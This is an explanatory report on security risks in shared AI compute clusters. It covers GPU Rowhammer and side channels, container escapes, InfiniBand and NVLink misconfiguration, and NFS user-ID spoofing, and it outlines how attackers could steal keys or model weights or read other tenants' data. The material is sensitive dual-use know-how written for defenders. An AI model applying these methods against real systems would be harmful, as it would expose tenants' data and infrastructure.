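Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. If a program reads one row of cells repeatedly and fast enough, charge can leak from neighbouring rows and change bits there, even if the program isn't allowed to access those rows. This problem, called Rowhammer, has affected ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (2025) reported changing eight bits this way on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU.

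Even one changed bit can be serious, because this memory also holds the GPU's page tables, which record which parts of memory each program can use. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) changed a bit in their own program's page table and gained access to the GPU's entire memory. On a GPU that programs took turns using, they could steal another program's cryptographic keys, copy a language model's weights, and reduce a model's accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. They also gained administrator rights on the server, even though it had an IOMMU (a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach) switched on.

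As a defence, NVIDIA recommends error-correcting memory, which repairs single wrong bits. It can slow these GPUs by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of their memory. *GPUBreach* found two cloud providers that left it off by default.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *GPUThor* that error correction is not enough. With it off, they produced between 72,000 and 377,000 wrong bits per gigabyte on four models of workstation GPU. With it on, they could still crash an A6000 about once an hour, which would put the machine out of service for about five and a half hours a day if each recovery took 18 minutes. They also gained administrator rights on the server in an attack that took less than two minutes after four days of preparation.

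An attacker may prefer a fault that nobody notices. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) considers a tenant who changes one bit in a cache that a model-serving program reuses across requests, to make the program give wrong answers that still look normal. The attack works only if the GPU has a vulnerable type of memory, tenants share it without hardware partitions, and the errors go undetected.

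These findings are most urgent for universities and small providers that share workstation GPUs. OSG (2026), a consortium for research computing, advised its members to look first at shared machines with the affected memory type, GDDR6, and to check that error correction and the IOMMU were on. Large training clusters normally use data-centre GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead. Among GPUs with HBM, *GPUHammer* found no bit flips on an A100, and *GPUThor* found none on an A30.

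A failed attack is weak evidence of safety, though. Known bit flips in workstation GPUs rose from a few to hundreds of thousands per gigabyte in just over a year, and *GPUBreach* notes that NVIDIA suggests in its security notice that newer generations, including Hopper and Blackwell, may be affected. But the A100 and later data-centre GPUs can confine a detected memory fault to the program that caused it, which would make it harder for an attacker to crash other tenants' work.

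### Multi-Instance GPU

MIG divides the GPU in hardware. On a 40-gigabyte A100, the smallest partition has a seventh of the computing units, five gigabytes of memory and an eighth of the cache. According to NVIDIA, each partition has its own path through the memory system, so one customer cannot affect another's work or scheduling.

The main benefit of partitioning a GPU is efficiency. By choosing partitions to suit each mix of jobs, Li and colleagues cut the average time to finish a job by 49% compared with giving each job a whole GPU. But the partition sizes are fixed, and an A100 allows only 18 layouts. An operator also has to stop every job on the GPU to change the layout, so a new tenant's arrival can interrupt existing tenants' jobs. The change takes about four seconds, and the jobs may then need minutes to reload.

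MIG partitions also share a driver. Red Hat notes that SR-IOV, a rival method on AMD's accelerators, separates tenants' drivers more completely but has higher overhead. NVIDIA's product page describes a stronger arrangement for Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, in which each partition belongs to a different virtual machine. Not every system with a Hopper GPU supports this option.

### PAGE404: leaks between MIG partitions

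*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) tested MIG on NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a Hopper GPU to an Arm CPU. NVIDIA's virtual GPU software doesn't support Arm systems, so the strongest separation available on this chip was to give each tenant its own container and MIG partition.

The GH200's GPU can read the CPU's memory directly. When it has read a region often enough, by default 256 times, the driver moves the data into the GPU's own memory. The hardware keeps count with 256 counters, and the researchers discovered that all MIG partitions use the same set. This gave them two ways to pass information between partitions:

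- In the first, a sender either takes over the counters that track the receiver's data or leaves them alone. The receiver then checks whether its data has moved, which tells it whether the sender meant a one or a zero. This channel carried about 8,500 bits a second, with 1.5% of them wrong.
- In the second, the sender keeps the shared driver busy and the receiver measures how long its own data takes to move. This channel carried about 8,100 bits a second with 4% errors, but it worked in only about half of the runs.

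Both are covert channels, in which the sender cooperates. The researchers also tested side channels, which leak information about a victim who isn't cooperating. By watching the counters, they identified with 94% accuracy which of ten programs a neighbour was running, compared with 10% for random guessing. They had altered the programs to use the kind of memory that the counters track, so an attacker might learn less from unaltered programs.

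The researchers learned more from the driver delays, which let them identify which of 20 language models the neighbour was running, also with about 94% accuracy. When they trained their classifier on one provider's machine and tested it on another's, accuracy fell to 72%, still far above the 5% expected from guessing. They could even identify programs that used only the CPU.

They also estimated how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model had processed in the prompt and answer combined, with an average error of 4.6. They tested 20 prompts on one small model that handled a single request at a time, and they assumed the attacker already knew which model was running. A busy service handles many requests together, which should make the estimate much harder.

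NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but did not consider them a security issue. It said that the leaked information was coarse and that tenants who don't trust each other don't share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues replied that their attacks don't need shared NVLink, and that tenants on a system with several GH200s could affect each other through the driver.

NVIDIA is right that the leak is coarse, since the researchers recovered program names and lengths but not prompts or weights. The point about NVLink does not apply to the main finding, because the two tenants in the tests were on partitions of the same chip. The second channel works because one partition can delay work in another, which should be impossible under NVIDIA's description of MIG.

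Earlier work cited in *PAGE404* had already found that MIG partitions share a cache of memory addresses, and that some information leaks between partitions of the ordinary cache. MIG still blocks direct access to a neighbour's memory and prevents most interference, but an operator should not assume that it hides one tenant's activity from another.

### How much could a hidden channel carry?

At 8,500 bits a second, a 256-bit encryption key takes 0.03 seconds to send. About four of its bits would arrive wrong, so the sender would have to repeat the key or add error correction, but sending it would still take well under a second. A terabyte would take about 30 years. The example company's model has 70 billion weights, which come to 140 gigabytes at two bytes each and would take about four years of continuous transmission.

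Channels like these are therefore poorly suited to stealing a large model but work well for stealing a key. A thief who steals the key to an encrypted checkpoint, and gets a copy of that file some other way, can decrypt the weights.

The thief also needs a sender, a program that already has the key and will transmit it. A malicious package that the company installed by mistake could do this, but with an internet connection it could send the key out directly. A covert channel is most useful where the operator has cut off such direct routes. Oak Ridge's Citadel jobs, for example, have no internet access, but each runs on nodes that no other project is using, so no neighbour on the same chip could receive the key.

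A competitor on the same chip might use a side channel to learn, without breaking into anything, that the company had begun to serve a new model or how long its answers were. That would be much less serious than losing the weights, but the company might never find out about it.

### Containers and virtual machines

Two tenants with separate accelerators do not share accelerator memory, but if they run in containers they still share the server's kernel and driver. A flaw in either can give one tenant control of the other's work. Sharing the driver also means that both tenants have to use whichever version the operator installs. Red Hat gives the example of one tenant who needs a new driver for its features while another needs the old one for compatibility.

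A virtual machine has its own kernel and driver. The hypervisor assigns it an accelerator and uses the IOMMU to restrict the accelerator to that machine's memory. An attacker who takes over the kernel inside one virtual machine still has to get through the hypervisor to reach another.

CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, shows why this extra layer is useful. The toolkit connects containers to GPUs, and part of it runs with administrator rights on the host. A malicious container could misuse that part to gain the same rights. NVIDIA released a fix, but in their 2026 audit of neoclouds, Nanos and colleagues found that some providers still hadn't installed it more than a year after the flaw became public.

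At several of these providers, the auditors escaped from their container and gained administrator access to the virtual machine running it. This did not give them access to the physical server or to tenants in other virtual machines, and they did not try to break through the hypervisor. The test shows that a virtual machine can contain this particular escape, but it provides little evidence of how hard the hypervisor would have been to break.

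One low-rated provider in the audit used an outdated version of Docker, a common program for running containers, with another flaw that could let a malicious container take over its host. Nanos and colleagues call it bad design to rely on containers alone to separate tenants. They also criticise relying on virtual machines alone, though less strongly, and they escaped from some virtual machines too.

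Using both layers helps because an attacker has to defeat both. If an attacker has a one in ten chance of getting through each layer, and the chances are independent, the chance of getting through both is one in a hundred. They are probably not independent, since an operator that leaves a container flaw unfixed for a year may also neglect its hypervisor. Installing updates promptly therefore matters as much as the number of layers.

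### What do tenants with separate accelerators still share?

Separate GPUs in one server still use the same main memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with an attacker on one GPU and a victim on another. The attacker repeatedly read its own data from the server's memory and timed each read. When the victim's GPU wrote to many different parts of that memory, the attacker's reads slowed down.

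As a covert channel, this carried only 20 bits a second, so a 256-bit key would take about 13 seconds to send. As a side channel, it revealed how long a language model spent on each answer. The researchers could use those times to rank answers by length, with a correlation of 0.99. They could also tell whether a model had refused a request, with up to 95.5% accuracy, provided that its refusals were shorter than its other answers. A refusal may mean that the user asked for something the model's rules forbid.

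The side channels worked only when the victim's model sent a steady stream of data to main memory, which can happen when the model is too large for the GPU. A widely used serving system that sent data in bursts did not leak measurably. Even in favourable conditions, the full attack succeeded in only about two thirds of attempts against a freshly started victim.

Song and colleagues demonstrated the underlying channel between containers and between user accounts. Virtual machines would not necessarily stop it, because two of them can share a memory controller, the part that handles reads and writes. Separate controllers nearly eliminate the channel, so on a server with two processors, each with its own memory controller, an operator could give each tenant one processor and its attached GPUs.

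The fast links between GPUs can leak as well. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2025) built a covert channel over NVLink that carried more than 70,000 bits a second between two GPUs. At that speed, the company's 140 gigabytes of weights would take about six months to send. But the channel is eight times as fast as *PAGE404*'s channel between partitions of one chip, so a tenant with a whole GPU is not necessarily harder to spy on than one with part of a GPU. Zhang and colleagues also found leakage between virtual machines on Google's cloud, where they could infer what a neighbour was doing in Blender, a 3D graphics program.

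### Leftover data

Tenants who use an accelerator at different times can avoid these timing channels, but the later tenant may find data the earlier one left behind. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, described how one program could read what another had left in a GPU's local memory, a small working area inside the chip. The flaw affected GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. On one AMD graphics card, it leaked about 5.5 megabytes each time a program ran on the GPU, according to ITPro's *GPU memory vulnerability could allow hackers to access LLM responses*. Trail of Bits' researchers used the flaw to follow another user's conversation with a language model.

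NVIDIA was not among the affected companies, but memory on its GPUs also needs to be cleared between tenants. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how NVIDIA's confidential computing, a set of hardware protections for data in use, erases GPU memory before anyone reuses the GPU. Operators that don't use this feature need another way to erase the memory.

The server's main memory can also hold old data from work done on the GPU. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) tested programs for running language models on one's own computer. The researchers put text markers into prompts and later searched main memory for them. They recovered all nine markers after one request, and all 16 after two more. Markers remained after ten idle seconds, but the researchers found none in the program's memory after it shut down.

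These were consumer programs, and a large provider's software may behave differently. The result still suggests that someone who escapes from a container on a model-serving machine could read earlier users' prompts as well as the current user's. The hospital could reduce this risk by restarting its serving program regularly, though each restart would briefly interrupt service.

Erasing a GPU's memory does not clear every trace of the previous tenant's work. The GH200 also has counters that record how often the GPU used a region of memory, though not what was in it. *PAGE404* found that these counters keep their values after a program ends if any other program is still using the GPU, and reset only when a program starts on an idle GPU. An operator can avoid this problem by giving the next tenant a GPU that has been completely idle, or a whole server that the operator has restarted and checked.

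### Which workloads need to share?

Whether the savings are worth these risks depends mostly on how many accelerators each tenant needs. If the operator of the 64-node example cluster allows only one tenant per node, each of the three tenants may leave up to seven accelerators unused in its last node. That wastes at most 21 of the 512 accelerators, or about 4%. Under the same rule, a provider with 200 customers who each need one accelerator would need 200 nodes instead of 25.

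Large training jobs fall under the first case, since they fill whole nodes anyway. Red Hat recommends whole GPUs for training and for work with strict legal requirements.

Finer sharing saves more on development, small experiments and serving. NVIDIA recommends the smallest MIG partitions for testing, small models and running many small jobs at once. On one recent GPU, each of these partitions has 35 gigabytes of memory. In *LLMs in Cloud*, a survey of model serving, Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026) explain that giving each service a whole GPU often wastes capacity, because the service may run out of memory while much of the computing power is idle, or the reverse.

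These small jobs don't have to share hardware with other tenants' jobs. On the example cluster, the university's students can use MIG partitions on the university's own 16 nodes. A student could at most learn something about another student's experiment through the partitions' shared counters. The company can run several of its own models on one GPU in the same way, and the hospital can keep its tests on its own eight nodes. Each tenant gets most of the efficiency of fine-grained sharing, and no two tenants share a server.

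A provider with many tiny customers cannot cheaply give each one a whole server. It can instead give each customer whole accelerators inside a virtual machine, and offer MIG partitions only for work whose owner would not mind another tenant learning what it is. A customer with more to protect should pay for a whole server, even if some of its accelerators sit idle.

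## How is the network divided between tenants?

Operators divide a network between tenants by labelling each tenant's traffic and having switches or network cards drop packets with the wrong label. Ethernet, InfiniBand and NVLink each do this differently, and the operator has to configure each one correctly. The labels control which machines can communicate, but one tenant's traffic can still slow another's. That slowdown depends more on spare capacity and on where the operator places each tenant's nodes than on the labels.

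### Why does training make this hard?

Much of the back-end network's speed comes from remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the other machine's operating system. A program registers a region of its memory with its network card, which issues a key for that region. The program sends the key and the memory address to a partner program on another machine, whose card can then read or write the region directly.

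Anyone else who has the key and the address can do the same without logging in, as *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) explains. Suppose the hospital's program on the example cluster writes a key and its address to a log that the university's students can read. A student's program could then use them to copy patient records from the hospital's memory. A firewall in the hospital's operating system would not inspect this traffic. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) points out that bypassing the operating system also bypasses its security features. The network therefore has to drop the student's packets before they reach the hospital's memory.

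Encryption would help protect intercepted traffic, but RoCE v2, the usual form of RDMA on Ethernet, has no direct support for it. NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management*, part of its requirements for AI clouds, still calls for encryption and mutual authentication on all traffic between servers, but gives no figure for the effect on training speed. *RoCE BALBOA* proposes adding the missing protection on the network card, so that data can still bypass the CPU.

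Any added delay matters because accelerators have to combine their results at every step. A single lost packet can stall the whole operation, according to *Multi-Tenancy In AI Clouds* (2026), a white paper from Netris, which sells network automation software. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) found that communication generally took 30% to over 70% of a job's running time once the job spread beyond one server, though one method of splitting the work kept the share below 10%. The test programs replaced computation with timed pauses that were probably too short, so real jobs may spend a smaller share of their time communicating. On the SAKURA internet cluster, the share was 16–19%.

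If communication takes 40% of each step and a security check makes communication 10% slower, the step takes 4% longer. For the company's 256 accelerators, that is like losing about ten. Operators therefore prefer checks that switches and network cards can make in hardware as packets pass.

### What does each boundary separate?

| Network | Boundary | What it stops | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
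| Ethernet | VLAN, VXLAN or a separate routing table | Traffic between different tenants' machines | Whoever controls the switches, or the network cards if they apply the rules |
| InfiniBand | Partition key | Ordinary traffic between nodes in different partitions | The operator, through the subnet manager |
| InfiniBand | Management key | Anyone but the subnet manager reconfiguring a switch or card | The subnet manager |
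| InfiniBand | Subnet-administration key | Untrusted changes to the network's directory | The operator |
| NVLink | NVLink partition | GPUs in different partitions sharing memory | The operator's controller, sometimes at a tenant's request |

### Ethernet

A virtual local area network (VLAN) puts a number on each packet, and switches deliver the packet only to ports with the same number. About 4,000 numbers are available, which may be too few for a large cloud. VXLAN wraps each packet inside another and allows about 16 million numbers. Switches use a protocol called EVPN to exchange the locations of each tenant's machines.

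A switch can also keep a separate routing table, called a VRF, for each tenant, so that it has no route between tenants. Juniper's *EVPN/VXLAN GPU Backend Fabric*, a design from a network equipment maker, combines all three. If tenants rent whole servers, the design puts each tenant's switch ports in a different VRF. Tenants can't change this from their own servers, even with administrator rights.

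Oracle also requires servers on its Ethernet clusters to authenticate themselves before they can access the back-end network. Its control system then sets up the switch port for the right tenant. The authentication system is on a separate network that back-end traffic can't reach.

### InfiniBand

InfiniBand has a central controller, the subnet manager, which discovers and configures every device on the network. Oracle explains that InfiniBand was designed for supercomputers, which many people share but one organisation controls, and where nobody expects an attack. The subnet manager communicates with servers over the same network it manages. A tenant with administrator rights on a bare-metal server can therefore try to send it false information or impersonate it.

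The partition key works much like a VLAN number. According to NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand*, both the network card and the switch it connects to can check the key on each packet. Each node in a partition is either a full member, which can communicate with every other member, or a limited member, which can communicate only with full members.

This distinction matters most in the default partition, which every node belongs to so that the subnet manager can reach it. NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines* tells operators to make the manager a full member and all ordinary nodes limited members. The company's nodes could then reach the manager through the default partition but could not reach the hospital's nodes. The company's nodes would also be full members of a second partition that contained only their own company's nodes.

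The management key protects the settings of switches and cards, which ignore any attempt to change them unless the message carries the right key. The subnet-administration key protects a directory of the network's devices and routes by showing that a request to change it comes from a trusted source. NVIDIA describes all these keys as access tokens, since they don't encrypt anything. Someone who tapped a cable could still read the data.

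Partitions also depend on the manager identifying each card correctly. It uses a number built into the card, but Oracle found that a tenant with administrator rights can change that number. If the university copied the number of one of the company's cards, the manager would detect the duplicate and might disconnect both cards. Oracle now records the numbers in the factory and gives the manager a map of which card belongs on which port. If a number appears on the wrong port, the manager disables only that port.

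Oracle also gives every device its own management key and changes the keys daily. It stops tenants' cards from sending the messages that configure the network, accepts only signed firmware on the cards, and limits how many requests a tenant can send to the manager. This is Oracle's account of its own service, so it is better evidence of what a careful operator has to do than of how well the network resists attack.

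### Two InfiniBand failures

In their 2026 audit of neoclouds, Nanos and colleagues found two InfiniBand networks with serious configuration errors. They used only standard diagnostic tools.

On the first network, the provider had created a new partition for the tenant but left the default one open. It had also set the subnet-administration key incorrectly. When Nanos and colleagues queried the network's directory, they saw 532 hostnames and endpoints, including names that identified other customers. They stopped there, so the test doesn't show whether they could have reached those customers' data.

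The auditors told the provider to delete the default partition key and change the subnet-administration key. NVIDIA and Oracle keep the default partition but make tenants limited members, which leaves the manager a way to reach each node. Changing the administration key may not hide the directory, because the directory can also accept requests without a key, which it treats as untrusted, according to NVIDIA's *Security Features*. An extra setting restricts what someone can request without a key, but it is off by default, according to NVIDIA's *Appendix*.

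The second network was the one whose provider had rushed to hand over its cluster. The tenant's four nodes were correctly set as full members of their own partition, but they were also full members of the default partition, which contained every node on the network. The provider had not set a management key either. The auditors could find 80 nodes, but their own four could not reach each other in a basic connection test.

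The missing management key may explain much of what the auditors could see. NVIDIA notes that switches and cards don't check partition keys on subnet management messages, which network-mapping tools commonly use, so partitions alone can't hide a network's layout. The operator also has to set management keys and choose a protection level that requires the key for reading settings as well as changing them.

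An operator needs to test from inside each tenant's nodes that they can reach each other but can't detect any other tenant's nodes, because a few failed connections don't prove that the network is isolated.

### NVLink in rack-scale systems

NVLink needs its own boundary because, in a rack such as NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, GPUs in different servers can share memory over it. The default partition contains all 72 GPUs. An operator can divide the rack into smaller partitions, and the switches block NVLink connections between them. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* specifies that a GPU can belong to only one partition at a time and that partitions don't share links. It also warns that NVLink partitions don't separate tenants on other networks or in storage.

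NVIDIA's advice on how much to rely on these partitions has varied. One version of its *Network Isolation* assigns each group of NVLink-connected GPUs to a single tenant. What appears to be a newer version allows several tenants in one group, each with its own partition. NVIDIA also suggests that many operators don't need partitions, because the scheduler and the software that manages memory sharing often provide enough separation. That is reasonable for teams that trust each other, but unrelated customers with administrator rights may be able to change software on their own nodes.

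Tenants can have some control over the partitions. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partitioning* describes management software that lets a tenant create a logical partition and choose which of its GPUs to include. The operator's software then configures the switches. It removes the default rack-wide partition, and an unassigned GPU can share memory only with the others in its tray (a server within the rack, usually with four GPUs). A new tenant therefore starts out separate from the rest of the rack.

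Tenants in different partitions still share the rack's controller, so they aren't fully independent. NVIDIA warns that if a technician moves a tray before removing its GPUs from their partition, the controller can end up with contradictory records that it can't correct. The only known fix is to reset the controller to its factory settings, which disrupts every tray in the group.

### Data processing units

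An operator can also enforce boundaries on a server's network card, if the card is a data processing unit (DPU) such as NVIDIA's BlueField. The computer inside the card examines the first packet of a new connection and can then give the card's built-in switch a rule for the rest, so most packets pass through at full speed. Because the rules are on the card, an operator can separate several tenants on one server.

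This works only if the tenant can't control the card. In the default mode, which NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* calls "host-trusted", a bare-metal tenant can control it. Nanos and colleagues explain that in this mode the server's administrator can use a private link to the card's processor to install a new operating system on the card.

By default, the administrator can also switch the card to a mode in which it acts as an ordinary network adapter. On a BlueField-3, this turns off the processor that applies the operator's rules. In the design in NVIDIA's *Network Isolation*, the cards keep tenants apart on the front-end network without any special configuration of the switches. A tenant that took control of its card could therefore remove the boundary around itself, unless something else in the network blocked its traffic.

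Zero-trust mode is meant to prevent this. It can close the private link, stop the server from replacing the card's firmware or taking ownership of its ports, and block access to its hardware counters and tracing tools. The operator controls the mode from the card's own operating system or a separate management controller, and the tenant can't turn it off from the server. NVIDIA lets operators apply each restriction separately, so a customer should ask which ones are on as well as whether the card is in zero-trust mode.

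Reinstalling the server's operating system doesn't clean the card, because the card keeps its operating system and firmware in its own storage. Nanos and colleagues therefore advise operators to reinstall the card's software and firmware between tenants, even when they have locked the card down.

DPUs mainly protect the front-end network. On the back-end, NVIDIA's designs use related cards called SuperNICs, which ship with their internal processor inactive. Isolating a tenant's training traffic would then still depend on the switches and, with InfiniBand, on the subnet manager.

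### Congestion

Even when all these boundaries work perfectly, one tenant can still slow another down, because tenants with different labels may share a cable, switch or network card that can carry only limited traffic.

A shared network card can become a bottleneck even when the link has spare capacity. In *MTRDMA*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had one tenant send data at 91.5 gigabits a second over a 100-gigabit link. When a second tenant on the same card opened 100 connections and sent very small messages over them, the first tenant's speed fell to 3.3 gigabits a second, although the link was carrying only about 38 gigabits a second in total. The second tenant had filled the card's fast memory, which holds about two megabytes of details such as the state of each connection.

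Limits on bandwidth barely helped, because the second tenant used little bandwidth. Wang and colleagues instead limited how many connections each tenant could open, which reduced the loss in a similar test from 94.5% to 0.08%. The limit has to be low, since this card's performance starts to drop at between 50 and 100 connections per port. If ten tenants shared a port equally, each could have only five to ten connections. The method also doesn't work for tenants who fully control their own virtual machines. A tenant with a whole server avoids the problem because nobody else uses that server's card.

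Tenants with separate servers can still compete for the links between switches. The published measurements vary widely:

- *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025) ran three jobs at once, each on thousands of GPUs and all sending data constantly. The worst loss of network speed was 5%.
- *MonkeyTree* (2026) cites a report from Alibaba that congestion slowed up to 36.1% of jobs. In its own test on 1,024 GPUs, jobs slowed by an average of 26%, even with a system designed to reduce congestion.
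- Raffi and colleagues found average slowdowns of up to 65% for one kind of job on about 1,000 GPUs of the Leonardo supercomputer in Italy. The scheduler had spread these jobs over more than ten groups of switches.

Spare capacity probably explains part of the difference. In the *MonkeyTree* test, the links between racks had a quarter of the capacity of the links to the servers. Juniper recommends equal capacity at both levels, which costs more but leaves fewer places for traffic to queue.

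The placement of a job's nodes also affects how much its neighbours slow it down. On JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany, Raffi and colleagues found that jobs whose nodes were all on one switch usually slowed by no more than 15%. For a 224-GPU job that had to span several groups, placing its nodes in blocks of four per switch cut the average slowdown from about 15% to 5%. A few small jobs ran more than 20 times slower than normal, but the researchers suspect that unstable communication software caused many of these cases. Inside an NVL72 rack, neighbours caused slowdowns below 1.5%, apart from rare cases of up to 4%.

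For the company, congestion mostly means a longer and more expensive training run. It also leaks a little information, because a tenant that measures its own delays could guess when another tenant is busy.

### How freely can an operator mix tenants?

To limit congestion, an operator has to consider which switches each tenant's nodes connect to. In Juniper's design, the first GPU in every server in a group connects to one switch, the second GPU to another, and so on, so each group shares eight switches. With the largest switches Juniper lists, one group holds 64 servers, enough for the whole example cluster. All three tenants would then share all eight switches, but traffic between GPUs in the same position would cross only one of them.

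With smaller switches, each group would hold 16 servers, and the cluster would need four groups. The company could have two of them, the university one, and the hospital half of the fourth. The tenants would share only the links and switches that join the groups. But if the company needed four more servers, it would have to take them from the other half of the hospital's group. After many such changes, each tenant's servers would be scattered across the cluster.

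*MonkeyTree* proposes moving running jobs to bring their nodes back together. If the tenants are unrelated, each move adds security work, because the node gets a new owner and the operator has to clean it and change its network boundaries.

Placement is even harder when tenants are given single GPUs instead of whole servers. A job can avoid a longer route through the network by first passing data to the GPU in the same server whose position matches the destination's. If that GPU belongs to another tenant, the data has to cross the upper level of switches, which all tenants share.

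NVLink imposes a firmer limit, since a partition can't extend beyond one group of connected GPUs, usually a rack. A tenant that wants 64 GPUs in one partition can't use 32 free GPUs in each of two racks. If each rack has 72 GPUs, a tenant that needs 80 has to take eight from a second rack and connect them to the first rack over the slower back-end network. If the operator gave every tenant whole racks, 64 of the 144 GPUs in those two racks (44%) would sit idle. Partitions let other tenants use them, but then the operator has to trust the partitions to keep the tenants apart.

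Changing the boundaries also takes time, so an operator can't easily resize partitions every time a short job starts. NVIDIA tells operators to pause workloads and schedule maintenance before altering NVLink partitions, and its procedure ends with resetting the GPUs or restarting the nodes.

Transferring a node also requires changes on several networks, each with its own controller. Netris, which sells software to coordinate these changes, warns that they take effect at different speeds, leaving short periods when a tenant's isolation is incomplete. NVIDIA's documentation also describes a similar problem. After a tenant removes a GPU from an NVLink partition, the GPU can stay in the old partition even when the management software no longer lists it there. NVIDIA advises tenants to ask the operator to check the switch controller's records.

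When eight of the company's nodes pass to the university, the operator should therefore remove them from the company's partitions on every network and confirm that each change has taken effect before adding them to the university's partitions. If it adds them to the university's Ethernet network while they are still in the company's InfiniBand partition, the students could briefly have a path to the machines training the company's model.

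## What do tenants still share in storage and management systems?

Even tenants with their own servers usually share storage for datasets and checkpoints, as well as the systems the operator uses to run the cluster. Operators can keep tenants' files apart with separate directories, keys or file systems, but in most designs the operator can still read everything. Management systems are harder to divide because they have to monitor or control every machine. Operators also reassign servers from one tenant to another, and any data they fail to erase stays on the server.

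### Why is the storage shared?

All the nodes in a training job need access to the same files. Each node reads a different part of the dataset, and if a node fails, its replacement has to load the latest checkpoint. If the only copy were on the failed node's disk, the job could not continue.

Clusters keep active datasets and checkpoints on a parallel file system, which spreads them over many storage servers. When NVIDIA rents capacity from cloud companies, it expects file systems that thousands of machines can use at once and that can grow from about one petabyte to more than ten, according to its *Storage Requirements*.

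Raw data often goes in an object store instead. Guo and Tomlinson explain that an object store has no files or directories and supports only two basic operations, storing an object and fetching it. This simplicity lets it grow to exabytes (millions of terabytes) at fairly low cost.

Nodes may also cache copies of a tenant's data in their own memory or on local disks. According to NVIDIA's *High Performance Storage Architecture*, reading from a cache can be about ten times as fast as reading from remote storage. Because one tenant's data can be in several places, the operator has to control access to every copy and erase them all when the tenant leaves.

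A single large file system is more flexible for the operator than a separate one for each tenant. If the hospital in the example cluster needs another 50 terabytes, the operator only has to raise its quota.

### File permissions on bare metal

Many shared file systems identify users by number. One example is NFS, the Network File System, which NVIDIA requires for home directories. Red Hat's *The AUTH_SYS authentication method* describes a common NFS setting in which the node sends the user's number and the storage server relies on it. Suppose the example cluster uses this setting for all its tenants:

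1. A hospital researcher has user number 5001 and saves patient records that only user 5001 may read.
2. When the researcher opens the file, the hospital's node sends the storage server a request with the number 5001.
3. The server compares the number with the file's owner and returns the records. It does not ask for a password or any other proof.
4. The university rents bare metal, so its administrators decide which numbers the accounts on its nodes have. A request from one of those nodes can also carry the number 5001.
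5. The server sees the same number and returns the same records.

The file's permissions were correct throughout and would have protected it on a traditional supercomputer, where the operator administers every node and users can't choose their own numeric user IDs.

*Towards Remote Procedure Call Encryption by Default*, a 2022 internet standard by Myklebust and Lever, says this setting is still common, partly because giving every machine its own key is expensive at scale. *Nfsv4 Security* (2026), a draft for the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, says earlier specifications obscured the setting's "significant security problems" by presenting it as an optional means of authentication.

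A feature called root squash solves part of the problem. The administrator account on a Linux machine, called root, normally bypasses file permissions. AWS's *Lustre root squash* explains that the storage server can treat root's requests as those of an ordinary user with few rights. But a node's administrator can still send requests under another user's ID, so root squash would not protect the hospital's records.

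Object stores usually require a secret credential with each request, so they don't depend on numeric user IDs. But anyone who copies the credential can use it.

### Identity mapping and client keys

Lustre, a parallel file system common on supercomputers, can translate user ID numbers separately for each tenant. The Lustre Collective's *Practical Multi-Tenancy for HPC/Cloud in 2026* (2026) gives an example in which each tenant has its own directory and a range of 100,000 IDs. If the hospital's range starts at 100,000 and the university's at 200,000, the hospital researcher's ID of 5,001 becomes 105,001 on the server. A university student who claims to be user 5,001 becomes user 205,001, who has no right to the hospital's records. The university's nodes also can't open the hospital's directory.

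In 2017, the genomics institute Sanger described giving each tenant access to one subdirectory and mapping all of that tenant's users to a single identity.

Lustre normally uses a node's network address to decide which tenant the node belongs to. Buisson (2025), in *Changing nodemap membership paradigms*, explains that this is safe if users don't have administrator rights on their nodes. A tenant with those rights might change its node's address to one in another tenant's range. The Lustre Collective's design gives each tenant a separate virtual network to the storage servers, so an address from the hospital's range should not work on the university's network.

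A node can also use a secret key to prove which tenant it belongs to. The server finds the tenant that matches the node's address and then checks that the node has that tenant's key. A newer method that Buisson presented uses the key alone, so the operator doesn't have to update a list of addresses when a node moves. But any machine with the key then gets access, including one that passes to a new tenant with the old key still on its disk.

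Keys for individual users give finer control but can slow the system down. *Managed Lustre* (Wang, 2026) rejects Kerberos, a system for proving users' identities, because encrypting every packet adds overhead, but it gives no figures. Its design checks a node's identity once, when the node connects, and then limits the connection to one project's files. The server ignores user information sent by the node, so even the node's administrator can't get around the limit. The design does not sign or encrypt later messages, so their protection depends on the network.

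For NFS, the 2022 standard lets servers and nodes encrypt their traffic and check each other's identity. The standard identifies the machine but not the user, so a server that shares one directory among several tenants would still have to accept the user ID numbers that nodes send. In *Remote Procedure Call Identity Squashing via x.509 Certificate Fields*, Macklem and Lever (2026) propose putting one user identity in the machine's certificate. The server would then apply that identity to every request that doesn't carry stronger proof, whatever ID number the node sent. This suits a node that does all its work as one user. The proposal is still a draft, and a server without the feature would probably ignore the identity in the certificate and use the ID number in the request.

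### Separate file systems and encryption

Mapping and keys protect a tenant's files but don't guarantee how quickly the tenant can access them. A Lustre quota limits how much space a tenant uses, but not how fast it reads and writes. The Lustre Collective calls the lack of per-tenant speed limits the next major gap to fill. Without those limits, the company's hourly checkpoint can slow the hospital's jobs even if the two tenants' files are perfectly separate.

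A separate file system for each tenant solves both problems, but its speed depends on how many disks it has. A checkpoint that takes the company 30 seconds to save on the shared system would take a minute on a separate system with half the disks. Other tenants could no longer slow the save down, but the company couldn't use their idle disks. The operator would also have more systems to run and couldn't easily shrink one when a tenant needed less.

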